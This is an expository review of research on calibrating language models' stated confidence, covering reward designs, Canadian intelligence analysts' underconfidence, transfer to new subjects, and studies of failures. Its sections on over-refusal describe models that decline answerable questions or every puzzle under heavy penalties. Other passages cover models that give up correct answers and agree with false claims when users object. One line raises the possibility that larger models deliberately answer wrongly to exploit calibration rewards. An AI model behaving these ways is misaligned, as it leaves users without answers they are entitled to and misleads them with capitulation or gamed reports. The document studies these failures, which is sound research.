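Under every safe reward that depends on confidence in this way, stating confidence honestly earns the highest expected reward, but the penalty for a small error varies. Tan and colleagues order their rewards from those that punish overstatement less than understatement to those that punish it more. The Brier-log hybrid, at the cautious end, gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence.

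If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence under the hybrid lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. Under the Brier penalty, both lower it by 0.040. The table gives these reductions for six of the rewards, along with the overconfidence of three models after training on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. Negative overconfidence means the model was underconfident.

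| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 55 points | 38 points | 59 points |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 23 | 33 | 39 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 1 | 21 | 9 |
| Brier penalty | 0.040 | 0.040 | 6 | 15 | −6 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 5 | 18 | 2 |

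Tan and colleagues conclude that the models' errors tend to follow the range. This is clearly true from the first row to the fourth, but the cautious rewards didn't make the models more cautious than the Brier penalty did. The strength of the incentive may explain more than its lopsidedness. All three models began 43 to 53 points overconfident, and Overconfidence-1000 penalizes misstatement so lightly that training may have ended before it corrected the model's overconfidence. A fairer comparison would use rewards that penalize errors equally on average and differ only in which direction they penalize more.

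An average close to zero can also hide large errors. On Big-Math, the model trained with the ordinary Brier penalty was overconfident by only 2 points overall, but it was underconfident by 9 points on the easiest third of the problems and overconfident by 19 on the hardest third. People show the same hard-easy effect.

The hybrid reward also shows that a safe reward doesn't guarantee good training. The hybrid satisfies all the conditions, yet Qwen2.5-3B scored only 26.4% on DeepMath with it, compared with 42.4% when rewarded for correctness alone. Qwen3-4B's results on DeepMath are too erratic to support a conclusion, because the model often failed to write its answers in the required format.

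### The case for separate rewards

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that combining rewards for accuracy and calibration makes the two goals interfere with each other. As they trained Qwen3-8B on correctness alone, its average confidence on the 2024 AIME competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to 0.001, which means the model was becoming almost equally sure of every answer.

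They also report that overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on a measure that counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. Those figures match their five-test averages for the probabilities the model assigned to its responses. For the model's stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. This difference is consistent with sharpening, which affects a model's probabilities but not its stated confidence.

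Ma and colleagues argue that calibration training can interfere with accuracy. They assume that a model's more confident attempts are more often right. If the model is overconfident, calibration training pushes it away from high-confidence attempts, and so away from some of its best reasoning. They prove that, under this assumption, the direction of change that most improves calibration partly opposes the one that most improves accuracy.

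A single reward for accuracy and honest confidence can mix up the two goals. Suppose that out of eight attempts, six are right with 90% confidence, one is right with 10%, and one is wrong with 90%. The combined reward is 0.99 for each of the first six, 0.19 for the seventh and −0.81 for the last, an average of 0.665. Because the seventh attempt scores below the average, training makes its reasoning less likely, even though only its confidence was at fault.

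The proof concerns only the steps of training. The best possible policy under the combined reward is still to give the most likely answer with honest confidence. Every right answer also earns at least 0 and every wrong one at most 0, so the reward favours right answers overall. But real training stops well short of the best policy, so interference during training could reduce accuracy.

To address this, Ma and colleagues reward different parts of the response separately. The reward for the reasoning and the answer depends only on whether the answer is correct. The reward for the stated confidence depends on how close that confidence is to a target, which lies between the result of that attempt and the share of the group's attempts that were right. The table compares the three kinds of training.

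| Reward for Qwen3-8B | 2024 AIME, accuracy | Five maths tests, accuracy | Five maths tests, ECE | Three programming tests, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 40.0% | 57.4% | 0.37 | 51.4% |
| Combined | 32.8% | 56.5% | 0.14 | 48.2% |
| Separate | 41.6% | 60.8% | 0.13 | 51.5% |

The drop on the AIME amounts to only about two problems, because the competition has just 30. On three of the other four mathematics tests, the combined reward beat the correctness reward by 1.6 to 3.0 points. The correctness-trained model also did better, at 60.4%, when the test used its probabilities to measure confidence, perhaps because it didn't have to state a number. Compared with that figure, the combined reward lowered accuracy by about 4 points, while the separate rewards didn't lower it.

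The best evidence for separating the rewards is that when Ma and colleagues stopped doing so but kept the rest of their method, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and the ECE doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. This comparison doesn't depend on how well they reproduced another group's method. Reproduction could matter in other comparisons, because they describe GRPO with the division by the standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues had removed. If Ma and colleagues kept that division for the combined reward, it may explain some of the loss.

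The separate reward has a theoretical weakness of its own, since it uses the plain distance from the target rather than its square. Suppose five of eight attempts are right, and the target for each attempt is the average of the group's success rate and that attempt's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). The target is 81% for right attempts and 31% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which attempts are right should give 62.5% as its confidence, but it minimises the average plain distance by giving 81%. Squaring the distance would make 62.5% the best choice. The method worked well anyway, probably in part because the group's success rate keeps the target away from 0% and 100%.

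### Rewarding confidence in the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) keep the combined reward but ask the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. The model is penalized for any gap between the two confidences if its answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning if its answer is wrong. They trained three models on Big-Math and averaged the results over six mathematics tests. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

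| Model | Correctness reward | Combined reward | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half of it for Llama-8B, a model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It also had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in every row.

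Lee and Lee attribute the improvement to the model's assessment of its reasoning, but the extra penalties also favour caution. If both penalties had a weight of 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating about 63% confidence in its answer. That would lower the ECE of an overconfident model even if its assessment of its reasoning carried no information. The higher AUROC for Qwen3-8B, 0.83 against 0.76 for the combined reward, is harder to explain this way. For the other two models, the AUROC rose by only 0.01 to 0.02.

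### How much accuracy the reward costs

The four studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In nearly every comparison, the combined reward made calibration much better and accuracy slightly worse, usually by less than about 2 points. Damani and colleagues describe this as matching the accuracy of correctness training, while Ma and colleagues describe it as a trade-off. The clear exceptions are Llama-8B, whose accuracy fell by 7 points, and programming, where accuracy fell by 3. Gemma was 2 points more accurate with the combined reward than with correctness alone.

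Hard problems may account for much of the variation. An honest model with probability *p* of success earns *p*² on average under the combined reward, so it gains little from improving at problems it usually fails. Raising its chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the correctness reward, either improvement adds 0.10.

This explanation fits several results. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the combined reward lowered accuracy on the AIME but raised it by 2 points on an easier set of mathematics problems, which the model got right about 90% of the time. The Brier-log hybrid gives even less incentive on hard problems, adding only 0.016 for the step from 10% to 20%, and it produced the large loss in accuracy on DeepMath. However, none of the studies was designed to test this explanation.

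If this explanation is right, a smaller Brier penalty should help. With *k* = 0.5, raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.065 to the expected reward. The reward is still safe, but the incentive for honest confidence is half as strong as with *k* = 1. Tan and colleagues tested weights of 1 and 2 but nothing smaller. Separate rewards would avoid the problem altogether, because the reasoning would keep the full incentive to be correct.

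The models in these studies had about 2 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models would be more likely to exploit a reward for calibration alone by giving deliberately wrong answers. The existing results neither confirm nor rule this out. With the full-weight logarithmic score, Qwen2.5-3B collapsed on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, but the larger Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller 2-billion-parameter Gemma did not.

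## What makes experts and models too cautious

Overconfidence is more common in both people and models, but Canadian intelligence analysts have a long record of underconfidence. Models can also become too cautious, usually when training makes declining to answer safer than answering. A model that abandons a correct answer because a user objects is also under-assertive, though it may have been overconfident a moment earlier.

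### Forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa, and in internal versions of their reports they gave each forecast a probability on a scale from 0 to 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later recorded what had happened.

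The forecasts distinguished very well between events that happened and events that didn't. Ninety-four percent were on the right side of 50%, and the AUROC was 0.94. They explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study of political experts. But the probabilities were on average about 8 percentage points too close to 50%.

The Brier score was 0.074, made up of 0.240 for the uncertainty of the events, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.016 for miscalibration. Mandel and Barnes had left out forecasts with unclear outcomes and forecasts that used only words such as "could". Adding either group back, with a neutral value for outcomes nobody could settle, raised the score to at most 0.097. The analysts' skill therefore doesn't depend on which forecasts the researchers counted, but this check didn't cover the analysts' underconfidence.

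*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a later review of the Canadian research, again found high accuracy and significant underconfidence, whether or not the analysts had used numbers. It drew on data from the earlier studies, so it is only partly independent evidence.

### Accountability and easy questions

Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to answer to critical readers. An analyst must defend each forecast to managers and senior officials, while Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their forecasts anonymously and in bulk. Underconfidence was greater on forecasts that mattered more to policy (a median of 7 points, against 4 for less important ones), which supports this explanation. The analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply avoiding commitment.

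There is good evidence that the easiness of the questions was not the main cause of the analysts' underconfidence. People tend to be underconfident on easy questions, but these analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts, by a median of 11 points compared with 4 on the easier ones. Easiness may still have contributed, because even the harder forecasts had an AUROC of 0.91, so few of them can have been very hard for these analysts.

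Teamwork could also have made the forecasts more cautious. Managers reviewed every forecast, and other experts often commented on drafts. Suppose two analysts start from even odds, and each has separate evidence that justifies 75%. Together their evidence justifies odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%, but if they average their figures, they will still say 75%. Mandel and Barnes didn't directly test the effect of teamwork or accountability.

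In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts on the populations of cities, before and after a commercial calibration course lasting three to four hours. Nobody would hold the analysts to account for their answers, so the researchers expected overconfidence. On true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident even before the course. Accountability at the time of answering can't explain this result, but the easiness of the questions may, since the analysts got 80% of them right.

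The same analysts were badly overconfident when they gave ranges that should have had a 90% chance of containing a city's population. Only about 56% of the ranges did over the two tests, so the analysts' caution was not a fixed trait.

The course lowered their confidence on both tasks. This improved their ranges but worsened their underconfidence on true-or-false questions, much as Stone and Opel's advice had helped art students only on hard slides. The drop in confidence may be partly due to the course materials, in which trainees read that most people are overconfident and were asked to think of reasons they might be wrong. An organisation that buys such a course for experts who are already too cautious could easily make their calibration worse.

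### Correcting cautious forecasts afterwards

Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct if the forecasts discriminate well. Mandel and Barnes replaced each forecast *f* with

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ),

which raises the odds to the power *a*. Values of *a* above 1 push forecasts away from 50%. The best value was 2.2. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and 3 to the power 2.2 is about 11, so the corrected forecast is about 92%.

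The correction reduced the typical gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 points. It didn't change which events the analysts considered more likely, so resolution stayed the same and the Brier score fell from 0.074 to about 0.060. The researchers chose *a* using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, but one adjustable number is unlikely to overfit 1,514 cases.

Mandel and Barnes also tried a version of the correction that kept to the analysts' own scale, turning 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%. It worked almost as well, with a typical gap of 4.6 points, but an official who reads "10 out of 10" may stop preparing for the alternative. They warn other agencies against copying the correction without first studying their own forecasts. Readers who have learned that a source is too cautious may also already be adjusting its figures, and would then be adjusting figures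 that had already been corrected.

AI forecasts can also be too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system that became significantly more accurate when its developers pushed its probabilities toward 0 and 1, using a power of about 1.73. The best power for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, was 1.72. But the right correction varies with the questions. The model in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic data, so its developers adjusted the correction for each source.

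### Heavy penalties for errors

The clearest cause of excessive caution in models is a large penalty for wrong answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a fixed number of points that differed between copies.

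With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it was wrong less than 2% of the time, and it declined mostly on the hard puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

With a penalty of 20 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only above a 95% chance of being right, so it would have been sensible to decline often, but not always. The copy trained with that penalty declined every puzzle and earned nothing. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 still answered many puzzles, and it earned 0.56 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20.

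Timing probably explains the failure. A model makes many mistakes early in training, so a heavy penalty can make declining the better choice before the model has learned to solve the problems. Once it declines every time, it gets no more practice at solving them. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 came close to this, declining 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but it recovered and declined only 10% by step 300.

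In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) work out when training makes a model too cautious. One of their models got 70% of school mathematics problems right when it answered. If "I don't know" earns more than 70% of the reward for a right answer, which is equivalent to an error penalty of about 2.3, the first steps of training push this model towards declining. It can still recover if its accuracy rises quickly enough, before it stops attempting answers. Across their seven experimental settings, no run collapsed into declining if attempting an answer earned more reward on average than declining at the start of training.

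This suggests rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing the reward once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on logic problems where the model could either make an unproved claim for a guaranteed reward or risk an answer that a program would check. When the reward for attempts started high, the model risked an answer on at least 67% of the problems where it was correct. When they used the lower reward from the beginning, this share fell to between 4% and 15% and later recovered to at most 47%.

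Rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence seem to be a weaker cause of excessive caution. The ones Tan and colleagues tested made models no more cautious than the ordinary Brier penalty did.

### Training on refusals

Developers also train models to decline questions that have no answer, which can lead them to decline answerable questions too. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model earned a reward for declining unanswerable questions. When it received no penalty for declining answerable ones, it became much more conservative, and its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 led to higher accuracy and fewer needless refusals than a penalty of 0.5.

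The mix of training examples can also make a model too cautious. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) concerns models that answer from supplied documents and should decline if the evidence is insufficient. If training includes few questions that are hard but answerable, the model can learn to decline whenever the evidence looks messy. The paper proposes adding irrelevant text to documents that do contain the answer, so that messy evidence no longer signals an unanswerable question.

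Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" to questions it fails can also make it too cautious if developers test it only once per question. A model that answers some kind of question correctly 70% of the time will fail 30% of these tests, and those failures would train it to decline questions it usually gets right. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to decline, and that training in when to decline often fails to carry over to other subjects.

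### Giving way when users object

Dropping a right answer under pressure is a different failure from declining to answer. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026), a press release, describes tests of seven older models in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to endorse false statements that the user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. DeepSeek-R1 often replied sarcastically, and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret those replies, which is mainly why it seemed the easiest to persuade.

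Newer models still give way when challenged. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) reports that the models answered about 90% of climate questions accurately in English. But all 15 of the models that researchers challenged eventually agreed with false claims, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026).

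A model that changes its answer when challenged may be fixing an error, so a fair test counts both the right answers it changes and the wrong ones it corrects. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports both figures for four AI systems, which researchers challenged three times on each of 237 questions.

| System | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Net loss |
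|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 27 | 25 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 18 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 43 | 10 | 33 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest accuracy after the challenges, at 73%, but its accuracy also fell the most, by about 14 percentage points. An accurate model starts with more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so changing its answers at the same rate as a less accurate model lowers its accuracy more.

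*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir, 2026) found that, when challenged, two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters abandoned about 42% of their right answers to trivia questions and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a challenge improves a model's accuracy only if it was below about 24% to begin with.

Models' habit of giving up right answers when challenged seems to come from post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested how often they did this when the user asked "Are you sure?" Base models mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The change was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the only cause. When the user named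 a different answer, three of the models gave in about as readily on answers they had held firmly as on those they had held loosely, which looks more like obedience than doubt.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found lower rates. Models changed their answers in 4% to 11% of cases when asked if they were sure. When users asserted something false, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 13% to 27.5% of cases.

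### Overconfident and easily swayed

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues investigated how a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, though no such model existed. Gemma could see its own first answer in some conditions but not in others.

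Seeing its first answer made Gemma overconfident by 21 points, even when the other model's answer was hidden too. With its own answer also hidden, Gemma was almost perfectly calibrated. But it also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds should fall from 4 to 1 to

4 × (0.3/0.7) = 1.7 to 1,

or 63%, so the model should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. A drop of that size would take the model in this example to about 37%, and it would switch.

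When Gemma could see its answer, it still overreacted to disagreement by a factor of about two, but the boost from seeing the answer outweighed this. It changed its mind in 39% of cases, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden, and remained overconfident by 9 points. Models in ordinary conversations can see their earlier answers, so backing down when a user disagrees doesn't show that a model is underconfident overall. Unlike an adviser with a known record, an insistent user who asks "Are you sure?" provides almost no evidence, so the model has little reason to change its confidence.

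*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when strong reasoning models gave way, their written reasoning most often kept supporting the right answer throughout the conversation, even though their final answer switched to a wrong one. In those cases the model still had what it needed to answer correctly.

A model's tendency to give way to users is harder to correct than the analysts' caution. The analysts' forecasts were almost always on the right side of 50%, so a formula could correct their underconfidence by moving the forecasts further from 50%. When a model has replaced its answer with the user's, rescaling its confidence can't recover the original answer.

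### The cost of too much caution

With an error penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If it is right 90% of the time but states 70%, it declines, and it forgoes an expected

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per question.

A model that is right 60% of the time but states 80% confidence makes the opposite mistake. It answers when it should abstain, and loses an expected 0.6 points per question. Neither kind of miscalibration is safer in itself, because the harm depends on whether the threshold for answering falls between the stated and the true probability. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the threshold is 50%, so the cautious model still answers and its underconfidence loses it no points.

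Mandel and Barnes consider underconfidence the lesser evil in intelligence work, because unjustified certainty can do more damage than an underconfident forecast. That is a reason to demand strong evidence before acting, but not to report 75% when the evidence supports 90%. Officials may use the same forecast for decisions with very different stakes, and a forecaster who builds caution into the number decides for all of them how cautious to be.

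Mohamadi and colleagues' results on difficult competition mathematics show how much the right level of caution depends on the user. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with different error penalties. The scores in the last three columns are calculated from each version's shares of right and wrong answers, and show how useful it is to users who lose 1, 3 or 10 points for each error.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 10 |
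|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | 0.54 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The most cautious version is best for a user who loses 10 points per error. For a user who loses 3, it is no better than the version that never declines to answer, because it gives up about 26 right answers per 100 questions to avoid about 9 wrong ones.

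Developers of a general assistant can't know every user's stakes in advance, so they should aim for calibrated confidence and have the threshold for answering depend on the stakes. For now, the software around the model should probably apply that threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for an error, and the models still hardly ever declined to answer. When the researchers trained a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated, it adjusted only weakly.

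When the stakes are fixed and known, it may be better to build the confidence threshold into the model. Whenever errors were penalized, models trained for a particular penalty scored higher than one trained to state its confidence. The gap was largest for heavy penalties, where a threshold works only if the model can tell a 90% chance of being right from a 99% one.

A threshold also offers little protection if the model's confidence drops sharply whenever a user objects. Developers should therefore measure confidence again after an objection. It should barely change if the objection contains no new evidence, and it should fall if the objection is a sound correction.

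## Whether calibration learned on one kind of question carries over to others

A calibration reward works only where someone can check the answer. Developers can check answers to mathematics problems and quiz questions, but people also ask assistants whether a contract clause would hold up in court or whether a symptom can wait until Monday, and often nobody finds out whether the reply was right. If models learn calibrated confidence only for the kinds of question they trained on, the reward does little for these users. The evidence so far suggests that on new subjects, models keep much of their ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, but lose part of their calibration.

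### Experts outside their own field

Weather forecasters have had more practice with probabilities than almost anyone, but Gideon Keren reported in 1985 that meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions. Even within meteorology, the forecasters in St. Louis gave reliable probabilities of rain at a single point but not for the whole area. Practice may mostly teach forecasters how often it rains under particular conditions, which doesn't help them judge how likely they are to be right about ancient history.

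Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, found more signs of a general skill. In two online surveys, with 340 and 343 respondents, they compared superforecasters with less accurate forecasters and with undergraduates. Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of participants in each year of the US intelligence tournament, which covered too many topics for anyone to master.

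In one task, participants gave the numerical meaning of probability phrases such as "likely" or "almost impossible" in statements about world events. Superforecasters generally gave narrower ranges for each phrase and put the extreme phrases further apart. But the event described influenced their numbers about as much as it did everyone else's.

The other tasks tested reasoning. In one problem, 10 of 1,000 people have HIV and all 10 test positive, but so do 40 of the people without HIV. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 10 in 50, or 20%, chance of having HIV. The last row of the table gives the average for five such problems.

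| Task | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Turned down a test that couldn't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Chose a useful pair of records in a spy game | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Solved probability problems | 51% | 25% | 19% |

In the spy game, choosing at random would have produced a useful pair a third of the time, and only the superforecasters did significantly better.

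None of these tasks measured calibration. Superforecasters who got a probability problem wrong were usually about as far off as anyone else, so their advantage came from more of them knowing or applying the right rule. They had also worked in teams, while the other forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability. Most importantly, the researchers picked superforecasters for their accuracy, so the results may show that capable people do well at many tasks, not that practice at one improves another. That is compatible with Keren's result, because a good reasoner can still have little idea how often their guesses are right in an unfamiliar field.

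### Predicting one's own accuracy

Early results for language models were fairly encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. Later researchers have kept the method and asked what such predictions measure.

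Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models this way. They used multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, from medical exams and from simple arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning first, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of every option. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option, and its consistency as

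1 − *H* / ln *M*,

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. It takes no account of which option is right, as an example with four options shows:

| What the model does | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right option 97% and the others 1% each | 97% | 0.88 |
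| Gives a wrong option 97% and the others 1% each | 1% | 0.88 |
| Gives every option 25% | 25% | 0 |

If a model's confidence follows its consistency, it will be as sure of the second answer as of the first. It will also be surer of the second answer than of the third, even though the third, a blind guess, is 25 times as likely to be right as the second.

Yax and colleagues trained a copy of each model, together with a probe of its internal activity, to predict the original model's accuracy. They held back whole topics for testing, such as history and philosophy. Before training, the percentages the models stated barely correlated with their accuracy on these topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the gain could come from reading confidence from a probe instead of asking the model for a number.

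The researchers then checked whether confidence after training correlated more strongly with accuracy or with consistency. The table gives the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on topics held back from its training.

| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

When the model reliably chose a wrong option on a medical question, it often greatly overestimated its accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of blind guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was lower. Most of the other models showed the same pattern on medical and MMLU-Pro questions.

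The difference probably reflects how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The held-back arithmetic topic was multiplication by a single digit, and the models had trained on single-digit addition and harder multiplication. Ophthalmology has less in common with the other medical topics. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medical and MMLU-Pro questions, the models' confidence began to track consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence also tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the wording became less similar to that of the training questions.

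Arithmetic could also be a special case, because a model that fails at one long multiplication will probably fail at most of them, while its failure to recall one drug tells us little about whether it will recall another. But the researchers report the same trend with distance for every training set, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

The order of learning supports the same conclusion. On the medical and MMLU-Pro questions, confidence followed consistency early in training. Later it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-back topics. The models had apparently learned which training questions they got wrong, much as an outside observer could, and that knowledge was of little use on other questions, whereas consistency is available for any question. A probe placed halfway through the network also followed consistency, so the signal was not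 just a by-product of the final step, where the model computes its answer probabilities.

Confidence on new subjects may not depend on consistency alone. A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is high, and consistency is a good guide wherever a model is usually right. The models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger models that reason first may be able to base their confidence on more than consistency.

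### Calibration rewards on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues provide the main evidence that calibration training helps on new subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, using correctness minus a Brier penalty as the reward, and tested it on six other sets of questions. Its average accuracy was 56%, compared with 54% for a model trained only on correctness. Its expected calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-trained model and 0.40 for the base model.

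Discrimination carried over almost completely. The AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the new questions, while the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The individual results vary widely:

| New questions | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE, correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 42% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
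| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

The model was right on 91% of the common-sense questions, so it can't have been overconfident by more than 9 points on average. Its calibration error of 0.30 there must be mostly underconfidence, and its average confidence was probably around 61%. On SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time, the error must be mostly overconfidence, with an average confidence of around 46%. Accuracy differed by 79 points between the two sets, but average confidence differed by only about 15. The model was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was almost the same as the 62% it got on HotpotQA.

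The correctness-trained model's low expected calibration error (ECE) on common-sense questions is a coincidence. It gave nearly every answer a confidence of 85% to 100%, which was close to its 91% accuracy on these questions.

Results for two other models support the finding on discrimination. After the same training on HotpotQA, both OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B had a higher AUROC on the new questions than on HotpotQA (0.65 against 0.58 for OLMo, and 0.71 against 0.58 for Qwen3). The ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.20 for OLMo but fell from 0.23 to 0.17 for Qwen3.

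Training on mathematics carried over less well. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60 on five other sets, and its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25. The AUROC of a separate model trained to judge the mathematics answers fell more, from 0.78 to 0.55. The researchers suggest that a model may judge answers on new subjects better if it also produced them, or if its confidence had to adjust as its accuracy improved during training.

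### Why calibration is harder to transfer

Confidence based purely on consistency could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to 60 of 100 questions and varies its answer to the other 40. In training, it learns to state 90% for the first group and 40% for the second. Then it meets a harder subject:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Right, familiar subject | Right, new subject |
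|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with consistent answers | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 40 with varying answers | 40% | 40% | 10% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.30, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, falls only from 0.79 to 0.75. Ranking requires only that consistent answers be right more often than varying ones, which is true in most subjects. Calibration also depends on how much more often they are right, which the model can't work out from its own answers. For the same reason, weather forecasters' practice would help them so little with general knowledge.

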